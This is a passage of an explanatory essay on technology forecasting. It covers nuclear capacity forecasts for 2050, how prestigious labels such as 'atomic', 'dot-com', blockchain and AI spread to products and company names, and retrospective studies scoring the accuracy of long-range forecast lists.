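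If all six Community countries had built as much nuclear capacity per person as France, they would have had about 240,000 megawatts in 2000, a third less than the 1967 forecast of 370,000.

### Forecasts for 2050

At the end of 2024 the world had 417 operating reactors with a capacity of 377 GW, and another 62 under construction, according to *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* by Foro Nuclear, a Spanish industry body. Capacity had grown by 0.3 per cent a year since 2000. In 2025 the IAEA raised its projections for nuclear growth for the fifth year in a row. At the United Nations climate conference in December 2023, more than 20 countries had pledged to work towards tripling the world's 2020 nuclear capacity by 2050.

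| Forecast or target for 2050 | GW | Growth a year from 2024 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA low case | 561 | 1.5 per cent | Current trends in markets and policy continue |
| International Energy Agency, current policies | 728 | 2.6 per cent | Governments keep existing policies |
| International Energy Agency, stated policies | 784 | 2.9 per cent | Governments also carry out policies they have announced |
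| IAEA high case | about 990 | 3.8 per cent | Strong policy support, with small reactors supplying about 24 per cent of new capacity |
| Tripling pledge | about 1,180 | 4.5 per cent | Governments and development banks help to pay |

These growth rates are much lower than the 16.6 per cent of 1967, but they start from a much larger base. Tripling capacity would require adding about 31 GW a year, plus replacements for any reactors that close. In the 1980s, the busiest decade so far, about 22 reactors started up each year, and most were smaller than 1 GW. The small reactors in the IAEA's high case are meant to be cheaper because factories would make them in large numbers, but nobody has done this yet.

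Forecasts since 2000 have also been too low. In 2000 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, predicted 323 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide in 2020, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. The actual figure was about 390 GW, partly because of China. In 2007 Schneider and Froggatt called China's target of 40 GW by 2020 highly unlikely, but China exceeded it. Their prediction that the number of reactors worldwide would fall has been right so far.

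In May 2025 President Trump set one of the most ambitious national targets, 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the current US level. He also ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Faster licensing would help if regulation is the main cause of high costs, but it would do less to fix poor management or unfinished designs. The country's two newest reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget.

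## One technology in every product: electricity, radium, dot-com, blockchain and AI

The forecasts of atomic radios, cars and rockets followed a pattern also seen with other technologies. A technology succeeds strikingly in one use, and its name gains prestige. People then expect it to succeed in other uses, which are limited by different constraints, and someone predicts a date. Atomic energy's striking success was the bomb. Within weeks, writers were applying the word "atomic" to cars, wristwatches and home heating, and Woodbury later gave the year 2000 as the date.

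Most of the errors come from extending a technology to new uses, which is easy to overlook because the name stays the same. An atomic car engine would have to release energy gradually and protect a family sitting a metre or two away. A bomb has to do neither, so it was no evidence that an atomic car would work, but the shared word made it sound like evidence. "Atomic" even covered two different physical processes, since reactors use fission and Sarnoff's batteries used decay. Some futurists extend a favourite idea to every subject in a similar way.

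One way to check such a prediction is to replace the technology's name with a description of it. "Cars will run on atomic energy" sounded plausible to people who had just read about Hiroshima, but "Cars will carry a source of neutrons and gamma rays inside a 47-tonne shield" would not have sounded plausible to them.

A forecast can follow this pattern and still be right. Forecasts about electricity followed it as closely as those about atomic energy, and electricity did transform factories and homes, although it failed for a long time in cars.

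| Technology | Early success | Later use | Constraint in the later use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Telegraphs and lighting | Factory machines | Cost of rebuilding factories | Succeeded after about 40 years |
| Electricity | Telegraphs and lighting | Cars, around 1900 | Weight of batteries | Failed until the 2010s |
| Radium | Shrinking tumours | Health tonics | Damage to bone | Failed, with deaths |
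| Atomic energy | The bomb | Cars | Weight of the shield | Failed |
| Blockchain | Payments without a bank | Ordinary company records | Most firms already trust their record-keeper | Little use so far |

### Radium and "atomic" goods

Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898. Within a few years doctors were using its radiation to shrink tumours, and manufacturers were mixing it with zinc sulphide to make paint that glowed in the dark. Both uses worked, but factories taught the women who painted watch dials to point their brushes with their lips, and the radium they swallowed killed a number of them.

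Sellers soon began marketing radium for general health. Radithor, an American tonic of the late 1920s, was sold in half-ounce bottles of distilled water containing about a microgram of radium and a related isotope that added a similar amount of radioactivity. Radium cost at most about $100,000 a gram, so the microgram was worth no more than ten cents, but the bottle sold for about a dollar. Radiation can treat a tumour because it kills cells, but killing cells doesn't help a healthy person. The body also stores radium in bone. Eben Byers, an American industrialist, drank about 1,400 bottles and died in 1932 after losing much of his jaw.

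Radithor contained radium, as its label said. Other manufacturers put the word "radium" on butter, cigars and laundry starch that contained none, which made those products much safer. From 1916 to 1929 the American Medical Association approved devices for making radioactive water only if they produced enough radon, the radioactive gas that radium gives off. This standard protected buyers from false labels, but the approved devices still exposed them to radiation.

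The word "atomic" spread even more widely after 1945. The historian Paul Boyer counted 45 businesses with the word in their names in the 1947 Manhattan telephone directory, including the Atomic Undergarment Company. A few products did contain radioactive material. Kix cereal offered children a ring in which a speck of polonium made tiny flashes on a screen, and the toy maker A. C. Gilbert sold a home laboratory with samples of uranium ore.

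More often, "atomic" was a style. George Nelson's ball clock of 1949 had coloured wooden balls on brass rods, like a model of a molecule, and Franciscan's Starburst dinnerware of 1954 had a pattern of atomic stars. Nobody expected these products to use atomic energy, so they shouldn't be counted as failed forecasts. They show the word's prestige but aren't evidence of what reactors could do.

### How electricity reached factories and homes

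People misused the word "electric" too. Advertisements in the 1880s recommended Dr Scott's Electric Hair Brush for headaches and baldness, but the brush contained magnetised iron and no electric current. In the same decade, Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York that supplied current to paying customers.

In June 1911 the *Miami Metropolis* reported Edison's prediction that by 2011 electricity generated by water wheels would drive all the world's machinery. He thought the steam engine was already dying out. Electric motors did replace steam engines in factories, and they now drive nearly all factory machines and household appliances, but most cars, ships and aircraft still burn fuel. In 2011 water power supplied only about 16 per cent of the world's electricity, and steam turbines generated most of the rest.

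Edison's forecast of near-universal use largely came true, though he had allowed himself a hundred years and electrification was well under way by 1911. About nine in ten people worldwide now have electricity at home. But electricity still supplies only about a fifth of the energy that consumers use, so it has spread almost everywhere without replacing other fuels.

Electricity also took a long time to spread. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990); a dynamo is an electric generator. Edison demonstrated a practical lamp in 1879 and opened the New York station in 1882, but electricity was still rare at the end of the century.

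| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving American factory machines | American homes with electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5 per cent | 3 per cent |
| about 1920 | just over 50 per cent | 35 per cent |
| about 1930 | nearly 80 per cent | 68 per cent |

An 1882 forecast that every American home would have electric light by 1900 would have been badly wrong, because that didn't happen until the late 1950s.

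The buildings caused most of the delay in factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners had to place machines along the shafts rather than in the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor.

The first factory owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved little, because energy made up only a few per cent of most factories' costs. If power was 2 per cent of total costs and the motor saved a quarter of that, total costs fell by half a per cent, too little to justify scrapping a steam engine that still ran well.

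The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, repair one without stopping the others, and use the space under the roof for cranes and skylights. But the new layout worked best in a new, single-storey building. It also needed architects and engineers who could design one, and cheap current from large power stations. Most firms waited until their old plants wore out, and many rebuilt during the investment boom of the 1920s.

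Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was then about five percentage points higher than in the previous decade. David found that the growth in electric motors statistically accounted for about half of the increase. This is a correlation, and firms that bought motors may also have been modernising in other ways, but the timing fits his explanation.

Homes in the countryside had a different constraint, because power companies had to run miles of wire to reach a few customers. In 1930, only about one American farm in ten had electricity. Federal loans for rural lines began in the mid-1930s and helped connect most of the remaining farms within twenty years.

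### Tests available in advance

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. In the usual definition, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, such a technology spreads through many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity met all three criteria. Motors and lamps kept getting better and cheaper for decades, and the supply of current let inventors develop radios, refrigerators and eventually computers.

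The definition is hard to use for forecasting because it depends on whether a technology will spread through many industries, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict. Some of the evidence was available early, though. By 1900 people were already paying to use electricity for telegrams, street lighting, trams, metal plating and aluminium smelting, which are unrelated uses with different constraints. In 1955 governments provided nearly all the money for fission, mostly for weapons and submarines. In 1925 radium had two uses that worked, medicine and luminous paint.

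Forecasters could also have asked whether the technology worked at the size each use required. An electric motor can drive a sewing machine or a steel mill, and one power station can supply thousands of motors by wire. Small reactors failed this test because of the shielding they needed, as several physicists had explained by 1946.

Falling prices were another clue. American homes paid about 16 cents for a kilowatt-hour in 1902, less than Edison's first customers had paid twenty years earlier, and about 6 cents by 1930. In 1955 nuclear electricity had no commercial price.

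It is easy to devise tests that fit known outcomes, and these tests would have underrated the laser. The first working laser, in 1960, had no paying customers, and engineers joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Lasers now carry internet traffic, cut steel and read barcodes. Many unrelated customers are good evidence that a technology will spread, but a lack of them in its first few years is only weak evidence that it won't.

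### Dot-com names

The stock market provides a way to estimate what a prestigious name is worth by itself. Researchers compare a company's share price with the market around the day it announces a new name:

abnormal return = return on the share − return on the market.

Adding up the daily figures gives the cumulative abnormal return.

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, applied this method to 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The cumulative abnormal return averaged about 74 per cent over the ten days around the announcement of the name change. It was similar for companies with a lot of internet business and those with hardly any, and the researchers found no sign of a later decline.

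They called the gain permanent, but they could only show that it lasted through the months they studied. The companies changed their names before the market peaked in March 2000, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters over the next two and a half years. Nearly all the companies traded outside the main exchanges, as the investment researcher Owen Lamont points out in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*. A few eager buyers can move the price of such a share a long way. The ten days also include some before the announcement, so an investor who waited for the news would have missed part of the gain.

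A new name can also carry real information, since companies often change strategy at the same time. Investors took some notice of this, as prices rose more when a company announced other strategic moves along with its dot-com name. But that cannot explain cases of mistaken identity. Lamont describes how shares in Greenland Technologies, a New Jersey machinery company, swung on news about the island of Greenland in 2025 and 2026.

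Name changes after the crash are the best evidence that the name itself mattered. By December 2000 companies were dropping "dot-com" as quickly as they had added it. The head of E Team, formerly ETeam.com, which made software for managing emergencies, told the Los Angeles Times (2000), "We sell serious stuff for serious people." Raghavendra Rau's *Name Changes* summarises a follow-up study that found a cumulative abnormal return of about 64 per cent over the sixty days around an announcement that a company was removing the term. Sixty days leave more time for unrelated news to affect the price, so this figure is less certain than the ten-day one. Still, it would be odd if joining the internet business and leaving it had both raised companies' value so much.

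Rau's research on mutual funds found a similar effect. Funds that changed their names to match a fashionable investment style, or to escape an unfashionable one, attracted about 30 per cent more money than expected over the following year, but their performance did not improve.

Companies were already adopting names that evoked new technology before the internet. During a boom from 1959 to 1962 in electronics, which did go on to transform industry, a company that sold records and record players door to door renamed itself Space-Tone before offering its shares to the public. The share price rose from 2 to 14 within a few weeks, according to an account by the economist Burton Malkiel that Lamont quotes.

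The internet also spread, from about 400 million users in 2000 to about 6 billion in 2025. More dot-com companies survived than most people remember. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, published in strategy+business, reports that of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for trade between businesses, 55 per cent were still active at least two years after the Nasdaq's lowest point in 2002. People interviewed for the article usually guessed that about 90 per cent of dot-coms had failed. An active marketplace is not necessarily profitable, and investors could lose most of their money while the technology kept spreading.

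### Blockchain names

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check, so that people can agree on who owns what without trusting a central record-keeper. Its main success was bitcoin, whose price rose about 1,600 per cent in 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that by that December, former makers of juice, sports bras and sofas had moved into the business.

In *The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance*, Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues examined 82 companies in 13 countries that changed their names between December 2015 and June 2019. Of these, 31 took a name related to blockchain or cryptocurrency, and the other 51 were the comparison group. The researchers left out very small companies and thinly traded shares, which makes their result harder to dismiss than the dot-com result.

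In the day after the announcement, the blockchain group gained 32 per cent more than the market and the comparison group 5.5 per cent more. After 20 days the figures were 5 per cent and almost zero, and after six months the blockchain group's advantage over the market was 0.8 per cent. The paper calls the premium persistent, but most of it disappeared within a month. *Blockchain hysteria* (Jain and Jain, 2019) found that the gains lasted longer, about two months, and that five months after the change the abnormal return was negative.

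The companies with blockchain names also became less profitable in the following quarter, while the comparison group did not. Akyildirim and colleagues interpret this as harm from entering a speculative business, but struggling companies may have been more likely to choose such a name.

The most famous case is a small drinks company on Long Island. In December 2017 Long Island Iced Tea Corp. became Long Blockchain Corp. and promised to look for partners or investments in blockchain. Reports of the rise in its share price range from almost 300 per cent to 500 per cent, probably because they use prices from different moments. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put the rise at more than 380 per cent during the day. According to the SEC (2021), a broker who had received a draft of the press release told a friend, who bought 35,000 shares within hours and sold them within two hours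 of the announcement, for a profit of more than $160,000. The SEC charged both men, and the company insider who had supplied the draft, with insider trading.

Nasdaq delisted the shares within months. Newsday reports that the company's move into cryptocurrency failed and that it stopped filing annual reports. In February 2021 the SEC cancelled the registration of its shares.

Some companies with equally doubtful beginnings did enter the business. Riot Blockchain, formerly a maker of veterinary products called Bioptix, paid more than $11 million early on for mining equipment reportedly worth about $2 million. It later became one of the largest bitcoin miners in the United States. A name chosen to please investors is therefore weak evidence even of what the company itself will do.

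### AI as a label

Lamont found 33 companies on major American exchanges that had taken AI-related names by April 2026: four in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in early 2026. The Singing Machine Company, which sold karaoke machines, became Algorhythm Holdings, and The NFT Gaming Company became Gaxos.ai. As far as he knew, few of the name-change announcements had produced a large jump in the share price before April 2026.

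Allbirds, a maker of wool shoes, announced that it would rent out computing power for AI under the name NewBird AI. It had no experience with data centres or buying AI chips (Wahba, 2026, *From wool sneakers to GPUs*). It had just agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million. Its shares rose 582 per cent in a day. Soon afterwards Myseum, a social media company with annual revenue of $550, renamed itself Myseum.AI and its shares rose 129 per cent.

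In June Allbirds changed its name again, to Smartbird, and appointed a chief executive who had run an AI company. Its shares rose by more than 40 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Allbirds stock takes flight after announcing new CEO and name change*, 2026). The company had $100 million in financing but no customers or data centres (Constantin, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*, 2026). Later in the year the shares traded at about $2.50, roughly their price before the first announcement and 90 per cent below their peak (Protos, *The shoe company that pivoted to AI is dying*). The business may still succeed, and it has announced a partnership with Supermicro, an established maker of servers.

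Farran (2026), in *AI Rebrands*, counted at least 28 American companies that had renamed themselves or moved towards AI since 2023. At their peaks they were worth a combined $8.7 billion more than in the week before the change, an increase of 106 per cent, but they had lost more than half of that gain by July 2026. These figures exaggerate both the rise and the fall because they are measured at each company's peak. Seven of the companies, about a quarter, were worth less than before the change. Farran considers some of the moves convincing, especially those of former cryptocurrency miners such as Cipher Digital, which now supply computing power for AI.

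Large companies gain much less from talking about AI. Keil, Martin and Schiereck's *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* examined 526 announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024 and found an average return of −0.18 per cent over three days. Research from August 2026, described in Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different*, found that public signs of AI adoption did not predict a company's share returns over the next four months and had no clear link with its profit margins. Shares in companies that supply AI infrastructure did better. One of those suppliers, the chip maker Nvidia, had annual revenue of $216 billion when Myseum had $550.

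Regulators have acted against false claims about AI. The SEC brought its first such cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering software. Presto had said the software removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders.

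A case from April 2025 is a small example of a technology being extended to new uses. Workado advertised a tool that it said could detect AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, said the tool was only 53 per cent accurate in independent tests on general text, little better than chance. According to the agency, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, but Workado was also selling the tool for use on blog posts and web pages.

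How far such cases should lower anyone's opinion of AI depends on whether false labels are more common around weak technologies than around strong ones. In the notation of probability,

new odds that the technology is strong = old odds × P(false labels if strong) ÷ P(false labels if weak).

Products have been falsely labeled with the names of technologies that transformed the economy and of technologies that didn't. The first group includes electricity (magnetic hairbrushes), electronics (Space-Tone) and the internet (companies that were dot-coms in name only). The second includes radium (butter) and blockchain (iced tea). If false labels are about equally likely in both groups, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and finding such labels on AI products barely changes the odds that AI will be transformative.

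A company can falsely claim to do something with its product that other companies will soon be able to do. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases on the app. The prosecutors alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand. Three months earlier OpenAI had released Operator, an AI agent that could order groceries through a web browser.

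## Lists of forecasts checked decades later

Famous predictions are a poor sample of forecasts, because people tend to remember the ones that were absurd or uncannily right. A fairer test is to check every item on a list published decades ago. Researchers have done this for a few lists and found success rates from 14 per cent to about 76 per cent. Much of the difference comes from what they counted as a success.

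### A hundred innovations for 2000

The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It contains 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Kahn was known as a nuclear strategist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and the book drew on the work of the Hudson Institute, which he had co-founded.

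After the century ended, Albright had eight experts from industry and universities rate each of the 100 forecasts for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). A rating of 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that might still come true, 4 one that was just wrong, and 5 "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 met this standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

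This pass mark is stricter than it looks, because one doubtful judge can make a forecast fail unless another judge finds it remarkable. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and it fails. The judges differed greatly on how many forecasts had come true. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

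| Four best-rated forecasts | Four worst-rated forecasts |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, perhaps using satellites, lasers and "light pipes" | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Human hibernation for hours or days |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to homes | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| Many uses for lasers | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |

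The forecast about nuclear explosives was partly right about capability. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as making underground gas stores and putting out fires at gas wells. The practice never became normal anywhere else, and the judges seem to have marked the forecast down for that. The economist John Kay similarly considers another of the book's ideas, automated grocery and department stores, technically feasible but unwanted.

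Albright sorted the list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, but no other field did better than about 50 per cent. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Cheaper technology also attracts more users and inventors, who keep the trend going.

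Kahn and Wiener's high score in computing may partly reflect how quickly the field advanced. A forecast that something will happen by 2000 counts as correct even if it happens in 1975, so a field that moves faster than expected produces many successes. Kay thinks electronics was the one area where extrapolating from past progress in 1966 would have underestimated later progress. Some of the computing forecasts were also fairly safe, since many large companies already used computers in 1967. The high score shows that Kahn and Wiener foresaw the direction of computing, but not that they judged its speed correctly.

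### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Whether 45 per cent is a bad result depends on how many successes the forecasters expected. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000. They added that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

Muehlhauser thinks they most likely meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations would arrive. If so, they were about twice as confident as their results justified, a larger gap than psychologists usually find. When untrained people say they are 90 per cent sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions, they tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

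On the other reading, Kahn and Wiener agreed only that 90 to 95 of the innovations were very likely. If "a great likelihood" meant between 65 and 90 per cent, they would have expected roughly 60 to 85 to arrive. They would still have been overconfident, but much less so.

Muehlhauser's evidence for the first reading is a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If all 100 innovations on the main list were more likely than anything on the second, each must have had a chance above 83 per cent.

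That inference is a little too strict, because one list can be less likely than another as a whole even if a few items overlap. But Kahn and Wiener called the second list "substantially" less likely, so they can hardly have thought the items on the main list had only an even chance. Their best defence is that they say in the book that they are not trying to predict particular aspects of the future, but items listed as "very likely" are hard to read as anything but predictions.

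### The RAND Delphi study

RAND had published its own long-range forecasts three years earlier. They came from the first published Delphi study, a survey in which experts give estimates, see the group's anonymous answers and then revise their own. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, recalls that RAND's researchers distrusted ordinary meetings because the loudest person may prevail and experts dislike abandoning an opinion in front of their peers. In a related project, RAND combined tips from horse-racing experts, which were useful because anyone could check them the next day.

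For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half worked for RAND or advised it, and the others included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart.

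The first questionnaire asked the science panel to name inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer compiled a list of 49 from the answers. In the second round, each expert gave the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer then worked out the year by which each expert gave an invention an even chance of arriving, and took the median across experts. In later rounds they told the panel where most opinions lay, asked the dissenters for their reasons, and passed those reasons on.

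| Forecast | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The brackets contain the middle half of the experts' answers. Both ranges narrowed, as the method intends, but that doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate. The median date for personality drugs moved 67 years in two rounds, perhaps partly because Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question and some panel members had changed. The forecast about hereditary defects turned out well. In 2000, French doctors reported using gene therapy to treat babies born without a working immune system. Whether the forecast about drugs came true by 1983 depends on which drugs count.

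If a panel is well calibrated, only about half of the events it forecasts should happen by their median even-chance dates. But Gordon and Helmer left out this uncertainty in their summaries of the future. They wrote that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, people would have flown past Mars and Venus, and nuclear rocket engines would be becoming available. By 2000, fusion would be supplying energy and "men will have landed on Mars".

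The population panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. World population was about 3.1 billion in 1963 and growing by roughly 2 per cent a year. Simply continuing that rate would have given

3.1 × 1.02³⁷ ≈ 6.4 billion,

which is 5 per cent too high, while the panel was 16 per cent too low. Gordon and Helmer had noticed that the panel's forecast was well below the extrapolated curve. The experts expected birth control to slow growth sooner than it did.

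Gordon later judged 13 forecasts to have been on target, including organ transplants, automatic translation and central data banks. His "big misses" were fusion power, general immunisation, limited weather control, the population forecast and the landing on Mars. He called the review cursory, and it is also generous. He counted oral contraceptives as a hit, though they had been on sale in the United States since 1960. He also counted "psychotropic drugs", but doctors were already prescribing those in 1964, and the actual forecast was that society would widely accept drugs that change personality.

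The original report made no claims about its own reliability. Gordon and Helmer argued that governments plan decades ahead anyway, so they should at least collect expert guesses systematically. In *Analysis of the Future* (1967), Helmer described the aim of such work as replacing "haphazard intuitive gambles" with careful analysis. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the research institute IIASA, also defends forecasting, arguing that even an inaccurate forecast can be useful if it separates the uncertainty planners could avoid from the uncertainty they have to live with.

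### Mullins's 435 forecasts

The largest check of long-range forecasts is Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. It covers 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including the RAND report and *The Year 2000*. The researchers extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years and established the outcomes of 435 of them.

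A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was 37 per cent for technology, 41 per cent for population and 18 per cent for the economy.

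| How the forecasters worked | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a measured trend | 80 | 48 per cent |
| Judging a trend without measurements | 37 | 41 per cent |
| Models | 109 | 38 per cent |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30 per cent |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16 per cent |

The gap between measured trends and expert opinion is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the gap between measured trends and models. Mullins also gives a 16 per cent success rate for the RAND Delphi report, but the count beside it, 11 of 61, works out at 18 per cent and fits the study's total of 152 successes. Either figure would be the lowest rate for any document with more than a couple of forecasts.

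This is weak evidence against expert opinion in general, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the RAND report. The low rate could be due to the Delphi method, RAND's choice of experts or the ambitious developments Gordon and Helmer asked about. NASA's *Outlook for Space* had the best result among the larger sets, getting 19 of 28 right by continuing measured trends, but its subjects may also have been easier to forecast.

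Some of the RAND report's failures also come from the scoring. Mullins cites a forecast that the military would be using a lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984. The researchers decided that the bazooka, introduced in 1942, already fitted this description, and recorded an error of 42 years. But the RAND panel had described silent plastic projectiles lit by a match, which is hardly a bazooka. (Mullins left this forecast and 11 other extreme errors out of the statistical tests, which therefore cover 423 forecasts.)

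Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This approach suits inventions better than quantities. Mullins counted a 1967 forecast about population in 2000 as a failure because the situation it described had already occurred in 1965, even though the forecast didn't specify when that situation would begin.

### A window that widens with the horizon

Mullins found that long-range forecasts succeeded about as often as short-range ones, contrary to the usual assumption. The success rate was 34 per cent for horizons of ten years, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent for more than 20.

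The scoring rule explains much of this, because it allows an error of up to 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon. A ten-year forecast can be three years out in either direction, so the event can happen in any of seven years. A forecast made in 1967 about 2000 can be almost ten years out, so anything from about 1990 to 2010 counts. Equal success rates at short and long horizons therefore do not mean that the forecasts were equally precise.

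Mullins's own estimate of what guessing would achieve shows how much the wider window helps. It assumes that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a horizon of *t* years, a random guess then succeeds with probability

(1 + 2 × 0.3 × *t*) ÷ 59,

which is 12 per cent at ten years and 35 per cent at 33. The table averages this over each group of horizons, on the assumption that they are evenly spread.

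| Horizon | Success rate | Rate from guessing | Success ÷ guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34 per cent | 12 per cent | 2.9 |
| 11 to 20 years | 33 per cent | 17 per cent | 1.9 |
| 21 to 36 years | 36 per cent | 31 per cent | 1.2 |

By this measure, the ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guesses, while the longest did only slightly better than guessing. The 59-year range is arbitrary. A different range would change all the guessing rates, but guessing would still get easier as the window widens.

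The test cannot support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing. Mullins looked for evidence that a method was worse than guessing, and treated a lack of such evidence as proof that the method was better. Expert opinion passed with a success rate of 17 per cent in the trimmed sample, below the study's average guessing rate of 21 per cent.

The finding that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late covers only the 236 forecasts whose events happened, because an error in years cannot be calculated without an actual date. The other 187 in the sample had no such date. For a new technology, that usually means the forecast expected too much, as with the landing on Mars. The full sample therefore probably leans towards expecting too much too soon.

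Both kinds of error matter in judging expert opinion, because the experts were too optimistic about many developments and too cautious about the timing of others. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the trimmed sample came true at all, but those 19 events happened an average of six years earlier than forecast.

### An earlier study with the same rule

Mullins's method came from an earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins co-wrote. That study also used the 30 per cent rule, but horizon made a large difference. Forecasts for the next ten years succeeded 38 or 39 per cent of the time and longer ones only 14 per cent, even though the rule gave the longer ones a wider window.

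The two studies therefore disagree about long horizons despite using the same rule. They used different documents, and the earlier study excluded forecasts with horizons above 20 years as outliers. The technology forecasts in Mullins's sample did slightly better than average, so subject matter does not explain the gap.

They also disagree about experts. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In Mullins's trimmed sample, only a third of the expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with two-thirds of those based on measured trends. Nearly all of those expert forecasts came from one report, so Mullins's result does not refute the earlier one, but it does show how much such findings depend on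 which documents researchers choose.

The studies agree that quantitative methods were better than expert opinion at getting the date right, and that forecasters who missed the date were as likely to be early as late.

### Military forecasts for 2020

The most favourable result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), by two senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 forecasts about land warfare around 2020 from five sources dating from 1991 to 2000, including a magazine article, an Army project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts, with at least four scoring each one.

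A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in the developed world had built the system and proved it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti ignored how many armies had bought it, because that depends on politics and wars. They therefore tested forecasts of capability, whereas some of the other lists also include forecasts of adoption. The scientists could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for "half true", but most scores were 0 or 1.

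The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also report more generous measures: 81 per cent of the forecasts scored at least 0.5, and 89 per cent pointed to a promising direction for research. Only 59 of the 81 forecasts, or 73 per cent, scored above 0.5.

As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were more accurate. Those about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. They penalised forecasts for being too late as well as too early, so computing's good record can't be due only to fast progress making every "by 2000" forecast come true.

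Army forecasters were not necessarily twice as good as the forecasters in Mullins's documents, because the two sets of forecasts were scored by different rules. One of the 81 Army forecasts, from a book published in 2000, was that a drone would carry a laser to mark targets. American Predator drones had first carried such lasers in 1999. Under Kott and Perconti's rule the forecast is a success, because the technology existed by 2020, but under the 30 per cent rule it would be a failure, because a 20-year forecast for 2020 has to come true between 2014 and 2026.

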